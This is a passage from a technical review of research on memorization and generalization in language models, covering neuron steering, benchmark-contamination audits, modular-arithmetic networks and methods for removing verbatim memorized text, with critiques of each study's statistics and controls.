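| GPT-2-medium | Colours | inferred → memorized | 148 | 35.8% | 29–44% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | memorized → inferred | 64 | 70.3% | 58–80% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | inferred → memorized | 34 | 67.6% | 51–81% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | memorized → inferred | 41 | 65.9% | 51–78% |
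| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | inferred → memorized | 57 | 50.9% | 38–63% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | memorized → inferred | 13 | 92.3% | 67–99% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | inferred → memorized | 54 | 66.7% | 53–78% |

These totals are inferences, and two of them need an extra assumption. The total of 34 fits only if Huang and colleagues adjusted one figure by 0.1 percentage points to make the row add up to 100%. Because 66.7% and 33.3% would fit any multiple of three, the total of 54 comes from a later test that applied neurons from the colour task to addition, presumably on the same prompts.

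The true totals could also be multiples of these, but 13 is more likely than 130 for the group with the 92.3% flip rate. This group's percentages in the later test (15.4%, 69.2% and 15.4%) are also all thirteenths, and with 130 prompts every count in both tests would have to be a multiple of ten by chance. The best flip rate in the study would then be 12 prompts out of 13. If it were 120 out of 130, the interval would be 86–96%.

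The small number of prompts matters most when comparing the two directions. GPT-2-medium's 48-point gap on the colour task is far too large to be chance. With so few prompts, either of LLaMA's gaps, 15 points for colours and 26 for addition, could plausibly be chance. GPT-2's gap on the addition task is under 3 points.

### Why steering toward inference works better

Huang and colleagues conclude that generalization is a robust default state and that memorization is fragile. They support this by applying the same shifts to randomly chosen coordinates. In GPT-2-medium, 95.2% of inferred answers stayed inferred. They report that 8.4% of memorized answers stayed memorized, but in their table 8.4% is the share that became inferred answers, and 86.8% stayed memorized. Memorized answers were therefore only a little less stable than inferred ones in this model. The colour task in LLaMA fits their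 conclusion better, because random shifts turned most memorized answers into inferred ones.

Much of the asymmetry disappears if we leave out the "Other" outputs and ask how many of the remaining answers flipped:

| Model | Task | Toward inference | Toward memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Colours | 95% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | 71% | 82% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | 77% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | 100% | 100% |

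This comparison is imperfect because some prompts that ended in "Other" might otherwise have kept their original answers. Still, it shows that, except on GPT-2-medium's colour task, the shift toward memory is less successful than the shift toward generalization mainly because it breaks more outputs.

Using a single shift strength for both directions may contribute to the asymmetry. Huang and colleagues list one value of $\alpha$ per task, and a value that suits inference may be too strong for memory. Tuning the strength separately for each direction would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

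The model's starting preferences could also play a part. GPT-2-medium inferred about twice as many colours as it memorized, so many of its memorized answers were probably close calls. As a rough estimate, if the margins follow a bell curve and the shift moves every margin by the same amount in either direction, a 95% flip rate toward inference implies a rate of about 86% toward memory. The actual rate toward memory was 51%, so starting preferences explain only a small part of the gap between the two rates. GPT-2 started with the opposite preference on the addition task, with 62% memorized and 38% inferred. The same calculation gives a flip rate of 84% toward memory for that task, close to the actual 82%.

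For the colour task, a better explanation may be where each answer comes from. The shift is an average over many names and stories, so it can't contain Vicky's colour. At most it can make the model rely more on the story or more on its training to find the colour. The prompt contains "crimson" and only a few other colours, but not "red", which the model has to recall from the name alone, at a stage of training when it hadn't learned the names' colours reliably.

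In the addition task, shifting GPT-2 toward inference only requires getting it to start a calculation, which 99% of its training examples taught it to do. To shift toward memory, it has to produce one exact code out of ten, each of which appeared in only about one in a thousand training examples. Generalization may look like the default here simply because the model was trained on it far more.

### Memorization as a late correction

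Du and colleagues trained networks on sums with some wrong answers. The networks still computed the true sum before overriding it, which suggests another reason for the asymmetry. To see how the wrong answer replaced the true one, the researchers took a copy of the network saved before it had memorized anything and patched its activations into the final network, one MLP neuron at a time.

For 3536+4028, the true sum is 7564 and the planted answer was 6108. The neuron with the most influence on the planted answer normally responds to sums from 2000 to 4000 and from 7000 to 9000. Its activation on this problem was 2.07 in the earlier copy and 0.18 in the final network. Training had suppressed the neuron on this problem but left its general pattern in place. When Du and colleagues patched all the neurons in a later layer, the network lost most of its ability to give planted answers but could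 still solve new problems.

If language models memorize in the same way, disturbing the correction in almost any way will make the model give the inferred answer. Steering toward memorization is harder because it has to produce the right correction for each prompt.

But whether memorized or inferred answers are more fragile depends on what the experimenter disturbs. Du and colleagues also trained a network on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. Disabling the attention heads that carried the main parts of the question hurt inferred answers more than memorized ones. The memorized answers drew on several parts of the question, so the network could often still produce them when it lost one part.

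### The same asymmetry in factual questions

Studies of knowledge conflicts have also compared the two directions. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steered three small models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. In one direction, the models copied a false statement that sounded authoritative, and steering had to make them give the true answer from memory. In the other, the models tended to ignore a vague false statement, and steering had to make them copy it. The table gives the success rates at the best layer.

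| Model | Copying → recall (strength 30) | Recall → copying (strength 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 15% |

The paper's subtitle is *Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall*, yet recall has the higher success rate for every model. But the shift toward recall was ten times as strong as the shift toward copying, so which behaviour is easier to induce depends on whether we compare the size of the push needed or the share of prompts that eventually change. The flip rates of Huang and colleagues measure only the share of prompts that change, at the one strength they chose for each task.

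The strength of the stored knowledge matters too. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which covers knowledge conflicts in code generation, steering toward the prompt was easier when the model had probably seen little of the relevant knowledge in training, and well-practised knowledge was easier to steer toward. The GPT-2 results fit this pattern once we exclude the "Other" outputs. Steering worked well toward GPT-2's codes, which were well established when training stopped, and badly toward GPT-2-medium's stored colours, which were weak.

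### Small networks with a known rule

Nobody knows in advance which neurons in a language model contain the rule and which contain the memorized answers. Small networks that learn addition modulo a number $p$ are easier to study because mathematicians have worked out an exact solution.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 possible sums for $p = 97$. They assigned random answers to 35% of the training sums. The network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and was still almost 100% accurate on sums outside the training set.

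In the exact solution, the weights of each neuron $k$ form a wave with some frequency $\sigma_k$. With $N$ neurons, the network's score for a candidate answer $q$ is approximately

$$f_q(a,b) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{p}\,\sigma_k\,(a+b-q)\right)$$

When $q$ is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the score is 1. For any other $q$, the waves largely cancel and the score is close to zero. So a neuron that serves the rule should have wave-shaped weights. Doshi and colleagues measured this with the inverse participation ratio, or IPR:

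$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_f |\hat w_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |\hat w_f|^2\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_f$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in a neuron's weights. The IPR is $1/2$ for a pure wave, because its strength is split equally between two mirrored frequencies, and $1/p$ when all frequencies are equally strong.

The network's neurons fell into two clusters, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR, the network gradually lost the wrong answers but kept its accuracy on unseen sums. When they started with the highest IPR, it lost its accuracy on unseen sums but kept the wrong answers.

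Liu and Lu tried a similar split on a harder case, their networks with ReLU neurons instead of squared ones and up to 80% wrong training answers. With so many wrong answers, the network's own outputs on new sums were often wrong, so a successful split would have to bring out a rule that the outputs hid. Their procedure was:

1. Score every neuron and rank them.
2. Keep only the top $k$ neurons and measure the network's accuracy on a validation set. Repeat for every $k$. The most accurate selection is the generalizing group.
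3. Starting from the bottom of the ranking, add neurons until they reproduce the wrong training answers with a chosen accuracy. These are the memorizing group.

They used the IPR as one score and introduced another, called neuron strength, that doesn't assume waves:

$$\mathrm{Str}_m = \max|w_m|\cdot\phi\big(\max|u_m| + \max|v_m|\big)$$

Here $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the neuron's weights for the two input numbers, $w_m$ contains its output weights, and $\phi$ is the activation function. The score is roughly the most that the neuron could add to any answer. It did about as well as the IPR on addition and subtraction. On modular multiplication, where the weights don't form simple waves, removing neurons by strength brought a noticeable improvement, but removing them by IPR did not.

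In wide enough networks, the generalizing and memorizing groups had no neurons in common, partly because the procedure fills one group from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. Keeping only the generalizing group raised accuracy on unseen sums, especially when few training answers were wrong. With more wrong answers, the group shrank and the improvement was limited.

Liu and Lu checked how much of the rule they missed by selecting whole neurons. They compared the result with their frequency filter, which keeps every neuron but only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The filter recovered the rule almost perfectly when applied to all the neurons, but recovered much less when applied to the generalizing group alone. The neurons outside that group must therefore have contained part of the rule, mixed with the memorized answers, and selecting whole neurons can't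 separate the two when they share a neuron.

The filter also worked on a transformer, though less completely. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output matrix:

| Accuracy on | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct training answers | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wrong training answers | 100% | 36.8% |
| Unseen sums | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The filter works only because Liu and Lu knew that the rule for modular addition consists of waves. Nobody has a comparable description of how GPT-2-medium infers that Vicky is crimson, so experimenters who steer language models have to rely on general scores, as Liu and Lu did to select neurons.

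Image classifiers can also retain a rule that isn't apparent from their outputs. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several networks on images with partly random labels. As the networks memorized these labels, their accuracy on new images fell. Classifiers built on the networks' hidden layers, using the same faulty labels, usually lost less accuracy. Copying such a classifier into the network's final weights often improved the network's accuracy on new images without further training.

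However, some of this hidden accuracy may not come from learning. When many labels were wrong, a classifier on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 network did better than the full network did at its best. Those layers have many dimensions and still hold much of the original image, so a classifier can find useful patterns there even when the weights are random.

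## Steering pretrained models: memorized benchmark answers and verbatim text

Researchers must first identify what an ordinary pretrained model has memorized before they can test whether steering affects it. Most of this work concerns either benchmark questions that leaked into training data or passages that a model can repeat word for word.

### Stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally adjusts a model's weights to make correct final answers more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the rewards were meaningless, and Yan and colleagues attributed this to benchmark answers it had memorized during pretraining.

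The evidence for this is good at the level of whole benchmarks. When the model saw only the opening part of a question from MATH-500, it became better after training at completing the questions it had newly learned to answer. On the newer LiveMathBench it did not. Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which for an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $X$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

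A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text (question and answer together) rose, so the model was getting better at predicting these answers but worse at predicting text in general. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no sign of having memorized the benchmarks, both perplexities rose.

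To look for a mechanism, Yan and colleagues compared leaked questions (wrong before the training and right afterwards) with stable ones (right both times).

This split has a serious problem because the original model should, by definition, get every leaked question wrong, yet it answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly in the experiments below. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination from before the training, but then the model could already retrieve most of these answers and the first test must have missed this. That may have happened by chance, if the model samples its answers and can get the same question wrong once and right the next time. Alternatively, the two tests may have used different prompts or ways of reading the answers. In either case, many "leaked" questions may be ones that the original model could usually answer, from memory or otherwise.

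### Resetting layers

In the first intervention, Yan and colleagues restored the trained model's original feed-forward weights in layers 18–20, where they believe retrieval starts, or in layers 21–22, which they think adapt the rest of the computation to the retrieved answer. They also did the reverse, keeping the trained weights only in chosen layers and resetting the others.

| Model | Accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions | Accuracy on leaked MinervaMath questions |
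|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Original, with layers 21–22 from the trained model | 80% | 32% |

Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. These layers therefore contribute to the gain, but a good part of it remained after the reset.

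The evidence that layers 18–20 are special is weaker. Yan and colleagues reset three layers in one condition and two in the other, and accuracy on MinervaMath fell by a similar amount per layer, 5.3 points for layers 18–20 and 5 points for layers 21–22. They don't report resetting any other layers, such as 10–12, which would show whether the effect is local. The groups of questions also seem small, since every accuracy is an even number, which suggests 50 questions per group. If so, the two resets differ by three questions on each benchmark.

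Moving the trained layers into the original model was no more successful. On MinervaMath, the original model scored 50% unchanged, 42% with trained layers 18–20, and 46% with trained layers 18–22. Whatever training added must depend on changes throughout the network. Replacing the weights in layers 18–20 with random ones cut accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions to 34%, but randomizing three consecutive layers would probably damage almost any ability.

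Yan and colleagues also point to the stable questions, which the model continued to answer after every reset. But the model had already got these questions right twice, so they are easier for it and should be less affected by any disturbance. LiveMathBench is more informative. Accuracy on its newly solved questions stayed at 70% in all conditions, which fits the idea that the reset layers matter only for contaminated answers. But according to the appendix, the questions the model had solved all along were more sensitive to the resets. If so, the layers also contribute to answers on clean data.

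The team repeated the analysis on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 38 leaked questions. Resetting layers 18–20 cut accuracy from 39.5% (15 correct) to 2.6% (one correct), which is evidence that these layers are important within the Qwen2.5 family. The accuracy before the reset is another sign of noisy labels, because the trained model should have answered all 38 questions correctly.

### Scaling ten neurons

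Intervening on neurons had smaller effects. Scaling the ten selected neurons in layer 18, the most responsive layer, changed accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by only about 4% in each direction. On the clean benchmark, Yan and colleagues found no systematic pattern.

Ten neurons are about 0.05% of the layer, so an effect of four percent is not trivial. But the selection score favours neurons that promote the correct answer, and such neurons may serve reasoning as well as recall. Clean questions showed no pattern, which is some evidence that these neurons serve recall. Scaling ten random neurons, or ten equally active ones, in the same layer would have tested this further, but Yan and colleagues report no such control in the main text or appendices.

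The choice of layer 18 is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The appendix maps accuracy for all 28 layers and several scaling factors. All the values are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each was measured on 40 questions. The standard error would then be up to about 8 points. Accuracy varies a lot across the whole map, ranging from 35% to 55% even in the first few layers, where nobody expects the model to retrieve answers.

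One MATH-500 question asks for the infinite sum of $F_{n+1}/(F_n F_{n+2})$, where $F_n$ is the $n$th Fibonacci number. The correct answer is 2. With the neurons scaled up by a factor of 3, the model wrote a short program, invented output for it in which the partial sums rose past 2.5, and then concluded that the sums approach 2. Because this answer contradicts the working above it, it very likely came from memory. Yan and colleagues describe the unsteered answer as wrong, but the unsteered solution also states, through faulty arithmetic, that the first few terms add up to 2. The memorized answer may therefore have been influencing the model even without steering.

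### A gate for suspicious questions

Scaling neurons on every prompt would also disturb answers that have nothing to do with memory. Yan and colleagues therefore built a version that intervenes only when a gate opens:

1. Train a linear probe on layer 19 to recognize leaked questions.
2. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of the probe's scores on control prompts, so that about one control prompt in a hundred exceeds it.
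3. For each new prompt above the threshold, halve the activations of the 50 neurons in layer 19 that the probe ranks highest.
4. Compare the answer with the unsteered one.

| Questions | Gate opened | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
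| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

On the suspicious questions, 19 of 128 answers changed from right to wrong. Yan and colleagues report $p = 3.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the probability that all 19 changes would go in the same direction if both directions were equally likely ($2 \times 0.5^{19}$). But they had selected these 128 questions because the trained model got them right, so accuracy could only fall. Any intervention that changes enough answers would produce a significant result here, and so could running the model again.

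Rerunning the model probably explains only a small part of the drop. In the layer experiments, the trained model scored 98% on its leaked MATH-500 questions without any intervention, so rerunning might lose two or three of the 128 answers. Steering probably caused the other 16 or so losses. We can't tell whether it affected memory in particular, because Yan and colleagues don't report how many answers would have changed if 50 random neurons had been steered the same way. Even if the steering did suppress memory, 60 of the 79 answers on which the gate opened stayed correct, so either those answers didn't depend on memory or the 50 neurons weren't enough to suppress it.

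The unchanged scores on the fresh benchmarks show that the probe rarely mistakes their questions for leaked ones. They don't show how steering the neurons affects accuracy, because the model runs exactly as before when the gate is closed. The probe could also be recognizing the style of MATH-500 rather than leaked questions. Checking this would require knowing how often the gate opens on the stable MATH-500 questions, which the table doesn't include.

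The gated method makes sense as an audit. If a correct answer disappears when the suspected neurons are turned down, that answer is worth inspecting for memorization. The audit can't yet estimate what share of a benchmark score comes from memory.

### Shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, tried to estimate the score that a contaminated model would have had without contamination. Most of their evidence comes from models they contaminated themselves by fine-tuning, but they also applied the method to models that others had published.

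They started from LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B and fine-tuned each on 25,000 examples. For the contaminated versions, these included half of the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either in the original wording or paraphrased, and either once or five times. Clean versions saw general instructions or other mathematics problems. The team then scored MLP neurons in two ways. The comparative score is the typical difference between a neuron's activation in a contaminated model and in a clean one, over the contaminated questions $D$:

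$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(a_i^{\text{con}}(x) - a_i^{\text{clean}}(x)\right)^2}$$

The causal score measures what happens to accuracy $A$ when the neurons take the activations they would have in the original, untuned model:

$$C = \left(A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{con}}^{\text{patched}}\right) + 1 - \left(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}}^{\text{patched}}\right)$$

Neurons that have no effect on either model score 1. The score rises if patching hurts the contaminated model and falls if it hurts the clean one, so selecting neurons by score also checks for general damage. Because testing every neuron would take too long, Zhu and colleagues measured the causal effect of blocks of 512 neighbouring neurons. Neighbours in a layer have no special relationship, so a block may contain only a few neurons that matter.

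Patching about 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B, brought the contaminated models down to roughly the level of clean ones. Beyond 20,000, both kinds of model got worse. The team also ran the comparison with randomly chosen neurons, a control that Yan and colleagues' study lacks. For LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on the planted questions was:

| Extra training data | Unpatched | Patched | Score on a separate mathematics test |
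|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K's official training set | 35.0% | 28.5% | 24.6% |

Across both architectures, patching removed an average of 37% of the contaminated models' accuracy, or about 22 percentage points. The clean models' accuracy changed by an average of 3%, but gains and losses cancel in that average. The clean model trained on GSM8K's official training set lost 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues interpret this loss as the removal of an unfair familiarity with the question format. Some of the lost accuracy could also be real skill, since the same training raised the model's score on the separate test by about 8 points.

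Scores can be expected to fall toward the original model's, because each patch undoes part of the fine-tuning and patching every neuron would undo most of it. But the memorized answers disappear long before the other effects of fine-tuning do. Patching the same neurons also reduced the effect of contamination that had not been used to find them. On MAWPS, another set of mathematics problems, it cut a heavily contaminated model's score from 83.2% to 38.5%, while a clean model trained on general instructions went from 32.0% to 33.6%.

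The important test for contamination that the team did not plant used 19 published models from Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' patched GSM8K scores with their scores on MixEval, a newer benchmark, and report a rank correlation above 0.95. The correlation calculated from their table is about 0.97 with patching and 0.92 without it, so the unpatched scores already ranked the models quite well. Patching does more to correct the size of the scores, reducing the average gap between a model's GSM8K and MixEval results from about 6 points to about 3. Much of that change comes from a few models, such as llamaRAGdrama, which scored 45.2% on GSM8K before patching, 21.7% after it and 15.5% on MixEval.

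The method depends on a clean original model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination in theirs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably learned the benchmark answers during pretraining. Patching from the original model might undo reinforcement learning's effect on retrieval, but the patched model could still retrieve any answers the original had stored. Finding the neurons also takes 78 hours on three high-end graphics processors for each architecture.

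### Pruning neurons that hold a model back

Both of these methods lower a score that is too high, whereas Ali, Katz and colleagues remove neurons to raise scores in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). They suspect that models rely on rules of thumb that worked on earlier data, such as associating a keyword with an answer option, and that these rules hurt performance on a new task.

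Their method needs only ten example questions. It ranks MLP neurons by integrated gradients, as NeuronLLM does, but measures each neuron's contribution to whichever answer the model prefers, right or wrong. It then tries switching off the top 5% to 40% of neurons in a single layer and keeps the layer and percentage that give the highest accuracy. This raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 63.5% to 66.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Across five different draws of the ten examples, BoolQ accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

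Switching off the neurons that contribute most to a model's answer would normally make it worse, so the gains are surprising. They also depend on tuning. Choosing among the 256 combinations of 32 layers and eight percentages requires the correct answers, although ranking the neurons doesn't. Ali and colleagues report accuracy on separate test questions, so the tuning doesn't invalidate the gains, but the comparison with random pruning is fair only if random pruning gets the same search. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, random pruning left MMLU accuracy unchanged to two decimal places over about 14,000 questions. Switching off hundreds or thousands of random neurons should change at least a few answers, so the random pruning may have been much milder than the targeted pruning.

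Ali and colleagues look for dataset-specific habits rather than stored answers, and they choose neurons separately for each task. A rise in accuracy after pruning therefore doesn't show that the model has switched from memory to generalization. On a yes-or-no test, for instance, removing a bias toward "yes" could raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning.

### Verbatim text is entangled with ordinary language

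Success is easier to measure for passages that a model repeats word for word. The experimenter checks whether the model can still reproduce the passage and whether it still predicts other text well. Removing the passage without harming other predictions has proved hard. Chang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark was the first systematic test of methods for locating memorized data, and its results suggested that the neurons used to reproduce one passage also help reproduce others.

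Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, looked for the reason by comparing two kinds of memorized text. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens, called canaries, to the repeated stories. They then located the neurons responsible for the repeated text, switched them off, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the memorized text and new stories.

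Integrated gradients worked very well on the canaries but removed less of the memorized text when applied to the natural stories. A pruning-based method damaged the model more in both cases, and neither method could cleanly remove the stories.

The random codes in Huang and colleagues' planted addition task are much more like canaries than like a news article or a novel, so high flip rates on them may be weak evidence of how well one could steer a model away from reciting natural text.

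Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that training favours entangled solutions. A one-output example gives the idea. Suppose the model represents a story as $x = x_g + x_s$, where $x_g$ contains features that many texts share, $x_s$ contains features specific to this story, and the two are orthogonal. The model has to learn weights $w$ with $w \cdot x = y$. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the shortest such $w$, which is

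$$w = \frac{y\,(x_g + x_s)}{|x_g|^2 + |x_s|^2}$$

The share of the output that comes from the common features is then $|x_g|^2 / (|x_g|^2 + |x_s|^2)$. This is 90% for a natural story with $|x_g| = 3$ and $|x_s| = 1$, and 10% for a canary with the lengths reversed. Deleting only the story-specific part of $w$ would therefore remove 90% of the canary's output but only 10% of the story's. Removing the rest requires changing weights that also act on other texts.

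### Setting neurons aside during training

To try to keep memorized text from spreading through the network during training, Ghosal and colleagues first divided the neurons into a general group and a memorization group, and let repeated text change only the memorization neurons. The general neurons learned less because they no longer learned from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons still hurt the model, because the general neurons had learned alongside them and had come to depend on their output.

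Their solution, which they call memorization sinks, works differently:

1. Set aside 30% of the MLP neurons in each layer as sinks. The other 70% are active for every text.
2. Give every training text an identification number, and use it to choose which sinks are active. Each text activates 30% of the sinks, always the same ones.
3. Train the model normally, so that each text changes the shared neurons and its own sinks.
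4. After training, switch off all the sinks.

The method relies on forgetting. Training on later texts tends to overwrite what the shared neurons learned about a particular story, while reinforcing general patterns. A story's sinks are active for fewer other texts, so what they store lasts longer, and the model has less to relearn in the shared neurons each time the story comes up. Because most sinks are inactive at any moment, the rest of the network doesn't learn to depend on them.

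In the small model, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. Loss on new stories was about the same as with normal training. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text, with some repeated children's stories mixed in. With the sinks switched off, loss was still lower on the repeated stories than on new ones, but the gap was at most half as large as after ordinary training.

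The method can't help with a model that already exists, and the developer has to know which training texts are copies of each other. It still worked when up to 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but not when 50% were. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether someone trying to extract the text could still recover it.

### Zeroing individual weights

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* by working with weights instead of neurons. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The sample contained 64 memorized passages, half of which appeared more than five times in the training data,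 and 64 control passages that the model could not reproduce.

The researchers estimated how much each weight had contributed to memorizing a passage $x$. At each saved version $c$ of the model, they simulated a training step that included $x$. If $u_{c,\theta}$ is the amount that $x$ subtracts from weight $\theta$ in this step, and $\Phi_{c,\theta}$ is the average slope of the loss on $x$ with respect to $\theta$ along the way, the weight's influence is

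$$I_\theta(x) = -\sum_c \Phi_{c,\theta}(x)\,u_{c,\theta}(x)$$

A strongly negative value means that changes to this weight did a lot to lower the loss on $x$. Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's influences for the 64 memorized passages and set the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the finished model. They then checked the effects on the memorized passages and the control text.

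Zeroing 0.002% of the eligible weights (fewer than 20,000) stopped Pythia-1B from reproducing any of the 64 passages. Average loss on control text rose by less than 0.1, which means perplexity rose by less than about 10%. Larger ablations broke the model. Selecting weights using influences from only the first 2,000 training steps also worked, but required zeroing ten times as many. The researchers had to exclude the input embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. These had the largest influences, but zeroing them damaged performance on control text as much as on memorized text.

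Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 passages they then tested on, so the result doesn't show that zeroing these weights would also remove other memorized passages. Their baseline, zeroing the same number of random weights, is weak because 20,000 random weights out of nearly a billion probably have little effect. Zeroing the weights that most influence the control passages would be a better baseline.

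The measure of success also favours the intervention, because a passage counts as reproduced only if all 32 tokens are right. If the ablated model still got each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a whole passage only $0.9^{32} \approx 3\%$ of the time. A model can therefore remember most of the text and still have a count close to zero. Eichin and colleagues saw how fragile exact matches are when they couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the passages on an existing list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

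Recall of memorized text may also be unusually easy to disrupt. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer in models from several families. Later layers removed part of the noise, but they removed less when the model was reproducing memorized text. If general disturbance hurts recall first, a loss of recall with little damage elsewhere is weaker evidence that researchers have found where the memory is stored.

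Most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues zeroed were in attention layers, although the MLP layers had shown the strongest signs of memorization during training. In Pythia models of up to a billion weights, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 passages reproducible, but it also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. A search limited to MLP neurons would have missed this head. In models of 1.4 billion weights or more, no single head that they tried had this effect.

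### Neurons and weights

A more selective way to edit weights is to find directions that only a few training examples use. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) does this by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many examples share have high curvature, while those that mainly serve recitation have low curvature. Removing the low-curvature directions strongly reduced verbatim recall, and the method needed no list of passages to forget. The removal also hurt arithmetic and the recall of facts, but mostly preserved reasoning from a supplied text and logical reasoning without numbers. In Huang and colleagues' addition task, arithmetic counts as generalization, yet here it declined along with recall.

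The interventions differ in what they change and in whether the change is permanent:

| Study | What it changes | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, resets | all feed-forward weights in two or three layers | weights, permanent |
| Yan and colleagues, scaling and gate | 10 or 50 MLP neurons in one layer | neurons, at run time |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 5,000 MLP neurons | neurons, at run time |
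| Ali and colleagues | 5–40% of the MLP neurons in one layer | neurons, permanent |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 30% of the MLP neurons in every layer, set aside in training | neurons, permanent |
| Eichin and colleagues | up to about 0.02% of the weights, or one attention head | weights, permanent |
| *Loss Curvature* | directions in weight space | weights, permanent |

Zeroing individual weights allows much finer selection than switching off neurons. An MLP neuron in Pythia-1B has about 4,100 weights, so the 20,000 that Eichin and colleagues zeroed across many components are fewer than five neurons' worth. Switching off a whole neuron to remove one memorized passage also removes whatever else the neuron contributes.

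An operator can change neurons at run time for one prompt and not the next, which is useful for auditing benchmark scores. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights without the private or copyrighted text in them needs a permanent change, and would still have to test whether a determined user could recover the text from the changed weights.

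## Checking that the effect is specific and not general damage

Any large enough disturbance changes a model's answers, so a flipped answer alone doesn't show that the experimenter has found the neurons behind memorization or generalization. General damage is most plausible when the model flips from the memorized answer to the inferred one. The memorized answer may be a late correction, as in Du and colleagues' networks, and almost any disturbance can undo such a correction. Experimenters test for general damage by disturbing other neurons and counting how many answers flip.

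### Two random baselines

In the 2024 version of their study, Huang and colleagues applied the shifts they had computed for the selected coordinates to randomly chosen ones. The table compares the two interventions.

| Model and task | Direction | Selected: flipped | Selected: Other | Random: flipped | Random: Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium, colours | memorized → inferred | 83.7% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
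| GPT-2-medium, colours | inferred → memorized | 35.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-2, addition | memorized → inferred | 70.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, addition | inferred → memorized | 67.6% | 17.7% | 0% | 0% |

The random shifts left most answers unchanged, including 86.8% of the memorized colours and 92.1% of the memorized codes. This is good evidence that the choice of coordinates matters, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the random shifts were milder in three of the four rows, where they broke fewer outputs than the targeted ones. The best match is the shift of GPT-2's addition answers toward inference, where both kinds of shift broke 1.6% of outputs and the targeted shift flipped 11 times as many answers as the random one.

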